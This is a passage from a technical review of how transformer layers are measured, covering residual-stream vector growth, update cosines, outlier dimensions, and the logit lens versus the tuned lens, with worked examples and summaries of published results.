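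Liu and colleagues also found that the average angle in the middle layers is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers in the model. Accumulation alone would produce a weaker effect, since the average angle in network A falls only with the square root of depth. Doubling the number of layers reduces the angle by a factor of about 1.4 in network A, but by a factor of about 2 in the measured models. So the middle layers of deeper models do take smaller steps. Liu and colleagues think that these layers do similar work and average out each other's errors, which would make a phase change among them unlikely.

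Accumulation can also make a model's layers look redundant when they aren't. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) defines an "effective depth" from the average similarity between layers, measured with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how alike two sets of vectors are. The effective depth equals the number of layers, L, if all layers are unrelated, and 1 if they are all alike. If every layer adds an update of the same size, orthogonal to all the others, it is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. An 80-layer model of this kind would have an effective depth of 1.98 even though each layer contributes something entirely new, so a low value doesn't show that a model's layers are redundant.

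Fifteen of the sixteen models that Gahtan and colleagues measured fall 20 to 44 per cent below even this reference. Correlations between the updates, not differences in their size, largely account for the gap. The comparison with a formula makes this method useful because it separates the similarity that any sum would show from the similarity that a particular model has learned.

### Length inside a lens

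Length has a different effect when a researcher projects hidden states onto the vocabulary. If a hidden state grows by 5 per cent per layer without changing direction, the logits obtained by multiplying it by the unembedding grow at the same rate. In a vocabulary of three tokens, initial logits of 1, 0.5 and 0 become about 10.4, 5.2 and 0 after 48 layers. The first token's probability rises from 51 per cent to 81 per cent after 24 layers and 99 per cent after 48. On a plot, the model seems to become steadily more certain, although no layer has added any information about which token comes next.

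The final normalisation removes this effect, and every layer in this example would then yield exactly the same prediction. The logit lens includes that step, so multiplying raw hidden states by the unembedding matrix without it is a different method. The normalised lens is the right default for a model that normalises before predicting. However, it makes the sharpness of the prediction depend on the whole vector, including coordinates unrelated to the token in question.

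### The bend in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

The best-known measurements of this kind come from Csordás and colleagues, who report a sharp mid-network transition in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran the model on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, and compared each layer's update with the hidden state it is added to.

The first quantity, the relative update size |u|/|h|, stays fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops markedly around the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers. The drop is steepest for the attention blocks. The second quantity, the cosine between the update and the hidden state, is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a while, and largely negative for the rest of the first half, then turns positive near the middle. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as erasing existing features, a positive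 one as strengthening them, and zero as writing new ones.

Their explanation for why later updates count for less is that each block adds its output to the hidden state. At the beginning of training, every block's output has the same expected length because every block receives a normalised input. The hidden state grows, so a late update turns it less than an early one. The model could compensate by learning larger weights in the late layers, but most training runs use weight decay, which penalises large weights. Figliolia and Millidge add that normalisation removes the length of the current token's hidden state from each layer's input. A layer can therefore scale its output to the average length, but the output will be too small for tokens whose hidden states are unusually long.

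An intervention provides some evidence for this account. Figliolia and Millidge built a transformer that stores length and direction separately and rescales each update relative to the current hidden state. In this model, layers at all depths contribute about equally, and training loss is lower than in an ordinary transformer, with the largest gains in the deepest models. The weakness of late layers therefore seems to come at least partly from how the ordinary architecture adds updates to the hidden state.

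Weight decay can't fully explain this growth, though. Heimersheim and Turner found that in GPT2-XL the attention weights do grow with depth, at about the same rate as the attention outputs. They also saw growing hidden states in models trained with weight decay. They suggest that growth is useful to the model because a layer that receives only normalised input can't easily delete old information precisely, but can overshadow it by writing new features at a larger scale.

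Growing vector length alone explains why late layers have smaller relative updates than early ones, but not why the change is concentrated near layer 40. With equal orthogonal updates, as in network A, the relative update size declines as 1/√l. In an 80-layer model, it would be 0.17 at layer 35, 0.15 at layer 45 and 0.11 at layer 80. This is a gradual decline, with no drop in the middle and no steady stretch before it.

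Growing vector length cannot explain the sign change. A cosine does not depend on the length of either vector, so making the hidden state a hundred times longer would not change the cosine's size or sign. Something about the direction of the updates must change near the middle of the network.

The sign change could even produce the drop. Suppose the hidden state has length 10, every update has length 3, and the cosine between them is −0.15. By the formula for the new length, the backward component cancels the growth, so the hidden state stays at length 10 and the relative update size stays at 0.3. If the cosine then switches to +0.15 while the updates stay at length 3, the hidden state reaches a length of 17.7 after ten layers, and the relative update size falls to 0.17. The plot would show a level first half followed by a drop, even though the updates are as long as before. This example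 doesn't fully explain the drop in Llama 3.1 70B, where the hidden state also grows in the first half. But because the sign change could contribute to the drop, the two bends that Csordás and colleagues found at the same place are not independent evidence for a boundary.

The sign change in the cosine is more general than the drop in relative update size. Csordás and colleagues report similar cosine patterns in all the Llama and Qwen models they tested, but the relative update size is steadier across the layers of Qwen 3, especially in the 14B model. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers contribute less than the late ones. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same sequence of positive, negative and positive cosines in models of different sizes, with the second sign change at a stable relative depth.

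*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds a less consistent pattern on a relational reasoning task. Late layers also make smaller updates that align increasingly with the hidden state, but the updates in the middle layers are close to orthogonal to it, and in Microsoft's Phi-1 the cosine trend appears to be reversed. Near-orthogonal updates followed by rising alignment look more like a gradual change than an abrupt one.

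The sign's meaning is also uncertain. Csordás and colleagues note that when a layer writes new features while erasing or strengthening old ones, the cosine reflects only the change to the old ones. They also warn that the interpretation may not fully hold if the model stores many features in overlapping directions. Their layer-skipping tests, which do not rely on the cosine, are better evidence of what the two halves do.

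### Neighbouring layers that cancel

Relative update size also doesn't account for later layers undoing an update. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of every pair of layers on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the updates of adjacent layers have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. Updates from layers further apart are mostly orthogonal or positively correlated. GPT-2 and the Phi models do not show this pattern.

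Patrawala and colleagues have good evidence that this is a learned mechanism. It is absent from OLMo 7B after 5 per cent of training and visible after 21 per cent. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed accordingly. They propose that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit.

Adding up step sizes therefore overcounts the lasting change. Twenty orthogonal updates of length 1 have a total length of 20, but they move the hidden state by only √20, or about 4.5. If each update instead has a cosine of −0.2 with its neighbours, the hidden state moves by about 3.5. Orthogonality accounts for most of the gap between 20 and 3.5, and cancellation removes about a fifth of the remaining 4.5. Because cancellation is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, a bar chart of update sizes will overstate the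 lasting contribution of those layers relative to the final third.

The same mechanism may explain part of the negative cosines that Csordás and colleagues found. The hidden state contains the previous layer's update, so an update that opposes its predecessor also slightly opposes the hidden state. If updates are 0.3 times as long as the hidden state, a cosine of −0.2 with the previous update contributes about −0.06 to the cosine with the hidden state. Some of the apparent erasing could therefore be layers correcting what the previous layer wrote. As these corrections fade out, the cosine would rise towards zero but would not become positive, so some other change is needed to explain the positive values in the second half.

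### Coordinates that outweigh the rest

Dividing by length doesn't help if a few coordinates make up most of that length. For example, Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states at each layer of Pythia 12B, which records how much each coordinate varies across tokens and which coordinates vary together. They compared the matrices of every pair of layers with a cosine, ⟨A, B⟩ / (|A| · |B|), which treats each matrix as one long vector and removes differences in overall scale.

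The resulting map shows a block boundary at layer 4, with the layers before it very unlike those after it. Two outlier dimensions that first appear at that layer cause the boundary. When Belrose and colleagues removed these dimensions, the blocks disappeared, and the similarity between layers declined smoothly with the distance between them.

A small calculation shows how two coordinates can do this. Let the hidden state have 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates, each with variance 1. A layer then raises the variance of two of them to 1,000 and leaves the other 998 alone. The similarity between the covariance matrices before and after is

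(998 + 2 · 1,000) / (√1,000 · √(998 + 2 · 1,000²)) ≈ 0.07

The layer changed only 0.2 per cent of the coordinates, but a score of 0.07 makes it look as if it replaced nearly everything. The two coordinates also hide later changes. If the next twenty layers completely rearranged the other 998 while keeping their total weight in the matrix, the score between the first and last of those layers would still be above 0.999. Outlier dimensions can therefore create a boundary where they appear and a plateau after it.

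The sudden onset is a real property of the model. A massive activation is an extremely large value at a particular token and coordinate. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that it emerges at a single layer, after which the affected token's hidden state keeps almost the same direction across later layers and different inputs. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that the large values appeared early in a GPT model and in Pythia 160M, then passed along the residual stream. In networks without residual connections, they still appeared early but mostly failed to propagate. One layer can therefore write a large value that remains in every later hidden state, so its presence there doesn't show that all the later layers work differently from the earlier ones.

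The problem also occurs in older models. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. The cosine between two vectors x and y is a sum with one term per coordinate, x(i) · y(i) / (|x| · |y|), so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributes to the average similarity of random words. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99 per cent. In XLNet's final layer, the largest coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

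They removed the most dominant coordinates and checked how much of the variation in cosine similarity the remaining ones still explained. With three coordinates removed, the rest explained 99.6 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's input embeddings but only 23 per cent in its last layer. A cosine curve across GPT-2's layers therefore measures the whole vector at the start and mostly three coordinates by the end. A bend in the curve may come from this change in what it measures.

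Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual coordinates to zero and found that removing the ones that dominated cosine similarity did not have a similarly dominant effect on the model's predictions. A coordinate can still matter a great deal to the model even if it has far too much weight in a similarity score. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which deleting an outlier direction badly damaged performance.

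They standardised the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Earlier studies had found that cosine similarity between word vectors stops matching human similarity judgements in late layers, as if the models discarded word meaning there. After standardisation, the match improved and held across all layers, so the apparent late phase was an artefact of using cosine similarity.

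These corrections are also measurement choices. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) subtract each layer's average vector before comparing neighbouring layers. Suppose a token's hidden state is (100, 1) after one layer and (100, −1) after the next, and the average over all tokens is (100, 0) at both. The raw cosine is 0.9998. After subtraction, the vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the cosine is −1. The raw cosine is high because the large shared component persisted, while the centred cosine reflects only the part specific to this token, which reversed. Standardisation goes further by giving a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as the one that varies most, which can amplify noise. It seems best to report both the raw and corrected curves and to trust a boundary more if it appears in both.

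Removing outliers also matters for the sign change. If one coordinate supplies 99 per cent of a hidden state's squared length, the cosine between that state and an update depends mainly on whether the layer increases or decreases that coordinate's magnitude. Repeating the measurement of Csordás and colleagues without the largest coordinates would show whether the sign change near the middle of the network also occurs in the rest of the vector.

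Outlier dimensions can distort a lens's predictions through the final normalisation. Take a hidden state with 4,096 ordinary coordinates of size 1 and one of size 640. Its root mean square is about 10, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary coordinates to a tenth of their size. If the unembedding gives the large coordinate little weight, all the logits shrink by the same factor and the prediction looks nearly flat. If a later layer removes the large coordinate, the lens's prediction sharpens abruptly, even though the other 4,096 coordinates haven't changed.

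The first token of a text needs separate treatment because its hidden state is often extremely long. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gahtan and colleagues found that this vector reached 310 times the usual length at layer 2. In an average over a 100-token passage, such a vector outweighs the other 99 together. When they left out the first position, the model's gap below the reference for effective depth rose from 24 to 41 per cent. Gemma 3 12B, the only one of their sixteen models above the reference, fell below it under every control they tried. Keeping the first token would have made Gemma's internal structure seem unusual.

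### The jump at the last layer

One jump remains after several of these checks. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (Shibata, Yano and colleagues, 2026) measures each layer's displacement as (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output. Displacement ranges from 0 for no change in direction to 1 for a reversal, and does not depend on vector length. In eight open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Qwen3, it is small in the middle layers and much larger at the end. For one of the eight, the figures show the jump mainly at the second-to-last layer.

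The jump grows during training. Shibata and colleagues summarise it with a jump rate, the increase in displacement at the last layer multiplied by 100. For Pythia 1B, this rises from 1.0 after a fifth of training to 11.2 at the end. The jump also appears in a Llama model trained to predict the next token from every layer. Liu and colleagues found large final changes in both angle and length in Pythia-410m, and Belrose and colleagues report that the covariance of the hidden states often changes sharply at the final layer. There is therefore good evidence that the last layer changes the hidden state differently from earlier layers, whether the change is measured by angle or Euclidean distance.

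Outlier dimensions could still inflate the jump. Removing the coordinate of size 640 from the earlier example would rotate the hidden state by 84 degrees, even though the other coordinates would stay the same. Measuring displacement on standardised hidden states would show how much of the jump remains.

Shibata and colleagues also tested whether a model needs the jump. They trained Llama-type models with 170 million, 1 billion and 3.4 billion parameters and added a penalty on displacement that was heaviest in the last layers. When they penalised only the last layer, the jump moved to the layer before it, so they spread the penalty over all layers. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model, the spread penalty reduced the last layer's displacement from 0.076 to 0.002, or from an angle of about 32 degrees to about 5. Most of the first 26 layers turned the hidden state slightly more than without the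 penalty. Average accuracy over nine tasks rose from 60.2 to 60.8 per cent, with similar gains in the smaller models.

These results suggest that a transformer can predict just as well without an abrupt last step. The jump is real in ordinarily trained models, but next-word prediction doesn't require it. It is less certain that the middle layers now contribute more to the prediction. A model trained with this penalty can reduce its late displacement by lengthening the hidden state before the final update, so that the same update turns it less. Because displacement is now part of the training objective, it is no longer an independent measure of how much each layer contributes.

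### Equal steps in fine-tuning

Step size causes the same confusion in studies of fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a new task. Researchers have often reported that fine-tuning mainly changes the late layers, and engineers use this as a reason to freeze the early ones. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) compared hidden states before and after fine-tuning at seven depths in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In 189 of 190 standard runs, the change increased towards the output.

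Late layers are closer to the output, where training computes the error, so they may receive larger weight updates. To test whether this explains the slope, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights changed by the same 0.1 per cent. If larger updates were the only cause, the slope should have disappeared.

In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, where each layer's MLP receives the output of its attention block, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 combinations of model and training objective. For OPT trained on next-word prediction, it rose from 0.21 to 0.30. In Pythia and CodeGen, where attention and the MLP process the same input in parallel, the slope stayed clearly positive in only 2 of 8 combinations. For Pythia trained on next-word prediction, it fell from 0.13 to zero. Nearly identical curves under standard training therefore had different causes in different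 models.

A slope that remains after the control does not prove that late layers are inherently more adaptable. A late hidden state inherits changes from all earlier layers, so it could differ more even if every layer changed equally. The contrast between architectures also depends on scale. When Billa equalised the steps in models with 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters, both designs kept a positive slope on next-word prediction.

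## Reading middle layers with the output matrix

Vector lengths and angles measure how much a hidden state changes, but not what the model would predict from it. Researchers often plot a prediction at every layer using the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W to an earlier hidden state. Many claims that an answer "emerges" at a certain depth rely on this method, which assumes that middle layers store information in the same directions as the final layer.

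### Setting the later updates to zero

In terms of any earlier hidden state h(l), the model's logits are:

z = W · Norm(h(l) + sum of the updates from layer l onwards)

The logit lens sets that sum to zero:

LogitLens(h(l)) = W · Norm(h(l))

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. After the last layer, no layers remain, so the lens returns the model's own prediction.

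Belrose and colleagues point out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement for the later updates. Those updates may have an average far from zero, which the model relies on as a constant correction. Suppose that every hidden state up to layer 29 gives the word "the" a logit that is 8 too high, and that layer 30 subtracts 8 on every input. Before layer 30, the lens can rank the correct token first only if its true lead over "the" is more than 8. At layer 30, the correct token moves to the top on many prompts and top-1 accuracy jumps, although the layer made the same change to every input and so added no information about the next token.

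### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the lens and applied it to a 48-layer version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, using a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top-ranked tokens were sometimes nonsense in the earliest layers, then matched the right part of speech or style, and then became better guesses, although some of these stages were missing for some tokens. After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final one was a comma, while the actual text continues with "billion". By the middle of the network, the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top.

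The plots also showed an apparent jump at the first layer, which the post calls discontinuous. nostalgebraist compared each layer's distribution with the final one using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(i) · log(p(i) / q(i)). It is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and large when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. By this measure, the first layer's output was already closer to the final output than to the input, and the later layers approached the final output smoothly.

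A reader objected that the KL divergence is not a distance, so its values do not trace a path through a space. When nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input instead, the first layer still produced a jump, but a much smaller one. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000. In an addendum to the post, nostalgebraist therefore calls the original picture of a jump followed by smooth convergence misleading.

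Another of the post's examples is harder to interpret. The text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma" and stops just before the last word of the repetition. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the lens gives this word a poor rank until the last few layers. The model may have retrieved the word late, or it may have retrieved it much earlier and stored it in directions that the output matrix does not read. The logit lens would give the same curve in both cases.

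### How drifting directions produce a sudden answer

The logit lens assumes that a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output (*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). nostalgebraist described a hypothetical model that would violate this assumption. Each layer could first rotate the hidden state arbitrarily and then apply its usual operations in the rotated directions. Such a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2, but the lens would return nonsense from its middle layers.

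Ordinary training discourages this in two ways. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so leaving most directions unchanged is easiest. Weight decay also favours many small changes over a few big ones. Belrose and colleagues found further evidence that layers update a shared prediction. In every layer of Pythia 6.9B, at least 95 per cent of updates pointed at least slightly towards lower prediction error.

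These pressures limit changes of direction but do not prevent them. Covariance similarity declines smoothly across the layers of Pythia 12B, even after the outlier dimensions are removed. This decline is a sign of representation drift, in which the same information gradually moves into different directions.

A two-dimensional example shows how steady drift can make an answer seem to appear suddenly. A model has 30 layers, and its hidden state encodes the answer to a yes-or-no question from the start. The hidden state is an arrow of fixed length that initially points up for "yes" and down for "no". Each layer turns it clockwise by 3 degrees, so after layer 30 it points right for "yes" and left for "no". The output matrix maps right to "yes" and left to "no", but it also maps up to "lamp" and down to "of", two irrelevant words. Each word's logit is 20 times the cosine of the angle between the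 arrow and that word's direction.

If the answer is "yes", the logit lens gives these results:

| Layer | Angle from the "yes" direction | Logit of "yes" | Logit of "lamp" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0 | 20 | below 0.001% |
| 5 | 75° | 5.2 | 19.3 | below 0.001% |
| 10 | 60° | 10 | 17.3 | 0.07% |
| 13 | 51° | 12.6 | 15.5 | 5% |
| 15 | 45° | 14.1 | 14.1 | 50% |
| 17 | 39° | 15.5 | 12.6 | 95% |
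| 20 | 30° | 17.3 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 30 | 0° | 20 | 0 | above 99.9% |

For the first 14 layers, the top-ranked word is "lamp", which looks like noise. The probability of "yes" then rises from 5 to 95 per cent in four layers. Every layer turns the arrow by the same 3 degrees, and a linear probe trained separately on each layer would recover the answer perfectly, even at layer 0. A researcher who looked only at the top-ranked words and their probabilities could still reasonably report that the model works out the answer around layer 15.

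Plotting log-odds would remove the sharp rise, as it does when the softmax alone causes a jump, but the plot would still be misleading. The log-odds of "yes" climb almost steadily from about −20 to about 20, which suggests that every layer adds evidence, even though the amount of information about the answer is the same at every layer.

### A translator for each layer

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct for both drifting directions and omitted constants. It passes the hidden state through an affine map before applying the logit lens:

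TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A · h + b)

Every layer has its own "translator", made up of a matrix A and a vector b. The matrix can rotate, stretch and mix directions, so it can undo drift. The vector adds the average of the later updates, which the logit lens sets to zero. In the two-dimensional example, the translator for layer 10 would turn the arrow another 60 degrees clockwise. With the right translator at each layer, the probability of "yes" would be close to 100 per cent at every layer, and the transition at layer 15 would disappear.

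Belrose and colleagues train the translators while keeping the model's own weights fixed. For each layer, they choose A and b to minimise the average of

KL(final prediction || TunedLens(h))

over a large sample of text. The target is the model's own output, not the correct next token, so the lens has no incentive to learn facts that the model lacks. Training starts with A as the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, and runs for 250 steps on about 65 million tokens in total. The choice of target has a drawback, since it rewards a lens for anticipating the final answer even where the model is still working on an intermediate step.

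The logit lens is a tuned lens with A equal to the identity matrix and b equal to zero. On its training text, a perfectly trained tuned lens therefore cannot have a higher average KL divergence from the final prediction than the logit lens. If the transition layer is the first layer where this divergence falls below a threshold, the tuned lens can only place it at the same layer or an earlier one. An earlier transition is unsurprising, so the useful information is how far it moves and whether the divergence curve keeps its shape.

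### Where the logit lens fails

In GPT-Neo 2.7B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even when extended to keep the model's last layer. Belrose and colleagues obtained sensible predictions from earlier layers on the same text with the tuned lens. Researchers using only the logit lens could have reported that the first two-thirds of the model's layers do nothing related to prediction.

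In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the logit lens often ranks the input token first in more than half of the layers. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the middle layers almost never looked like the input. This difference could mean that the input token stays represented through most of the layers in BLOOM and OPT but is lost immediately in GPT-2. It could also come from how closely the directions in each model's early layers match its output directions.

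Belrose and colleagues also measured the bias of the logit lens. They averaged its probabilities for each vocabulary item over a large body of text and compared these averages with the final layer's. An unbiased lens could be wrong about individual words, but its averages would match those of the final layer. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was around 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, it was only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes.

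A divergence of 4 to 5 bits means that the lens gives tokens 16 to 32 times too little probability, in a geometric average weighted by how often the final layer predicts each token. In the earlier example, where a token gains 0.5 logits per layer, an error of this size would make the token appear to emerge five to seven layers late. Tokens to which the lens gives too much probability would appear too early. The transition layer therefore depends partly on which words the researcher tests.

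The bias also undermines a popular interpretation of these curves, in which the model revises its beliefs as evidence comes in. A rational observer's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, but the probability of a token that the logit lens underrates predictably tends to rise in later layers, whatever the text is about.

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and it had lower perplexity in all the models Belrose and colleagues tested. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so a perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens's perplexity curves also varied less between separately trained models, which suggests that some of the apparent differences in how models use their layers came from the logit lens.

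### Evidence that the translators reflect the model

A trained map might use patterns that the model itself does not. Belrose and colleagues therefore tested whether the directions that influence the tuned lens's output also influence the model's. At a given layer, they searched for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the hidden state's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions inside the model, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the final prediction.

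At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. None of the directions tested strongly affected the lens but hardly affected the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since even the least influential directions had some effect on the model's output.

They also checked whether changing a layer's activations affects the lens and the model in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the components along a layer's ten most influential directions with values from a different text, then compared the change in the lens's prediction with the change in the model's. The two changes were more alike in later layers, and in every layer they were somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

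These experiments are good evidence that the tuned lens reads directions the model uses. They are weaker evidence about when the model arrives at a prediction, because a direction at layer 5 can affect the output by feeding a computation at layer 15. Barez and colleagues still describe the tuned lens as correlational, since the model doesn't necessarily use what the lens can decode.

Belrose and colleagues tested more directly for boundaries between layers by applying the translator for one layer of Pythia 12B to another layer and measuring the increase in prediction loss, which they call the transfer penalty. The penalty was small for nearby layers and tended to be lower between layers whose hidden states had similar covariance matrices (rank correlation −0.78). Transfer mostly worsened gradually as the layers got farther apart, whereas a switch to a different format at a particular layer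 should make translators from one side fail on the other. However, the penalty was higher when translators trained on layers with the outlier dimensions were applied to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

Translators also transfer between related models. Vicuna 13B is a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA 13B. When Belrose and colleagues used LLaMA's translators on Vicuna, they found no significant loss on assistant conversations, and the KL divergence on general text rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte. Fine-tuning therefore hardly changed the directions that the lens uses.

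### How far the transition layer moves

The choice of lens can change which examples seem to settle early. Belrose and colleagues used the logit lens and the tuned lens to compute the prediction depth of individual test questions in Pythia 12B. They compared these depths with how late in training the model had learned each question, which they took as a measure of difficulty. On a duplicate-question task, the rank correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens. With the logit lens, questions learned later in training tended to appear to settle earlier, the reverse of the expected relation. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

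In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) reports that a tuned lens reveals a computation six layers earlier than the logit lens does in a 12-layer model. Oskin built this 125-million-parameter model from components designed to be readable, and decoded what each layer adds to the hidden state. Given the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", the model continues with "worst". The logit lens shows the computation linking "best" to "worst" only in layers 9 to 11. With a tuned lens, a unit in layer 3 already promotes "worst", and one in layer 5 decodes to "opposite". Oskin concludes that the middle layers compute the abstract relation and the last ones choose the word.

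Oskin read the logit lens at the position where the model makes its prediction, but read the tuned lens at whichever position gave the most relevant words for each layer, so the difference in this example can't be attributed to the lens alone. Picking the best of several positions makes relevant words more likely to appear early with any lens. The early evidence is also weak. In layer 3, "worst" comes last in a list of five words, after "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration", and the list for layer 4 contains neither "worst" nor "opposite". The result comes from one prompt and one training run, so six layers is not a good estimate of how far transitions usually move.

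Oskin finds that average decoding accuracy in the middle layers rises from 5–8 per cent with the logit lens to 30–36 per cent with a learned linear lens. The logit lens decodes the output of 39 per cent of feed-forward units to a recognisable category of words, and at least one of the two lenses does so for 65 per cent. The logit lens therefore misses a great deal in this model because of drift. Neither lens can decode the remaining 35 per cent of units. Oskin suggests that individual units within a layer may use different directions, which a single translator per layer cannot correct.

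*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compared the lenses more systematically by measuring how often each one ranks the correct next token first in GPT-2 Small, using 204,800 tokens from Wikipedia articles. The gains in the table are in percentage points, relative to the previous layer.

| Layer | Logit lens accuracy | Gain | Tuned lens accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 2.3 | 9.0% | 5.5 |
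| 1 | 3.9% | 0.9 | 9.7% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.0 | 10.7% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 1.1 | 11.7% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 0.9 | 12.6% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 8.6% | 2.7 | 16.2% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 10.8% | 2.2 | 19.0% | 2.8 |
| 7 | 17.0% | 6.2 | 24.6% | 5.6 |
| 8 | 22.7% | 5.7 | 29.7% | 5.1 |
| 9 | 29.5% | 6.8 | 34.9% | 5.2 |
| 10 | 34.4% | 4.9 | 37.3% | 2.4 |
| 11 | 39.0% | 4.6 | 39.0% | 1.7 |

Balogh divides the network into an early "scaffold" phase, a "decision" phase in layers 7 to 9 and a terminal phase, and reports that results from both lenses confirm this division. The curve does climb more steeply from layer 7 with both lenses. The tuned lens adds about 6 to 8 points in every layer from 0 to 8, which raises the curve but changes its slope little. Drift that an affine map can correct therefore doesn't explain the steeper climb.

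The other boundaries are less certain. With the tuned lens, the gain per layer drops by more than half after layer 9, which fits a separate terminal phase. With the logit lens, the gain stays close to 5 points to the end, so the decision phase could reasonably extend to the last layer. In layer 0, the tuned lens shows a gain of 5.5 points, as large as those in the decision phase, while the logit lens shows only 2.3. Even the steep climb starts gradually, with gains already rising in layer 5.

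How far the transition layer shifts between lenses depends on the accuracy threshold. Accuracy first exceeds 10 per cent at layer 6 with the logit lens, four layers later than with the tuned lens (layer 2). It first exceeds half its final value at layer 8 with the logit lens, only one layer later than with the tuned lens (layer 7). The choice of lens therefore matters more for finding where correct predictions first appear than for finding where most of the accuracy is gained.

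### Larger and newer models

The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which makes it an easy case. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, compared the lenses on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-1.5B and Pythia-2.8B, using short questions with one-token answers. In Gemma, which has 26 layers, logit-lens accuracy on all five types of question was zero in layers 0 to 15 and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. For arithmetic, it went from 0.4 per cent at layer 20 to 54.5 per cent at layer 22. With tuned lenses, the answers first appeared two to five layers earlier, which is a substantial shift in a model of that depth, but they still emerged in the second half.

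Billa found the same late rise in logit-lens accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, where it occurs in the last quarter of the layers. Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers, show it too. The pattern is therefore not specific to one architecture, but Billa did not check it with a tuned lens in these models.

A small neural network trained to correct the hidden states found some answers in Gemma much earlier than either lens. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", it recovered more than half of the answers from layer 1, whereas the logit lens did not reach 10 per cent until layer 19. Billa takes this gap as evidence that the model first stores the answers in a nonlinear form. But the correcting network was trained on prompts paired with correct answers, so it may have learned to work out some answers itself. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on geography questions,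 although Gemma answers only 60 per cent of them correctly. There was no such gap for analogies and word transformations, where the logit lens found the answers slightly before the correcting network reached 50 per cent.

Billa's data also contain an apparent phase at the last layer. For geography questions in Qwen-1.5B, accuracy after that layer falls to 0.2 per cent with the logit lens but is 57.6 per cent with the tuned lens. Billa attributes the drop to a mismatch in normalisation. In Gemma the tuned lens does not remove the drop, which Billa takes as a sign that the final layer has a different structure. However, a correctly applied logit lens must reproduce the model's own output after the last layer, so any gap between the lens's accuracy and the model's indicates a measurement error. One possible cause is software that returns the last hidden state already normalised, so that the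 lens normalises it twice.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found that correct answers in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B become readable with the logit lens only at about layers 28 to 32. A "tuned lens" closed only 1 of 14 gaps in which the logit lens did not reveal an answer that the model could be made to give. Nadaf concludes that differences in direction between layers do not explain these gaps. But this lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, so it could not undo a general rotation, which requires mixing coordinates. Nadaf also trained it to match the final hidden state instead of the final prediction. The result does not show how a full tuned lens would perform on these models.

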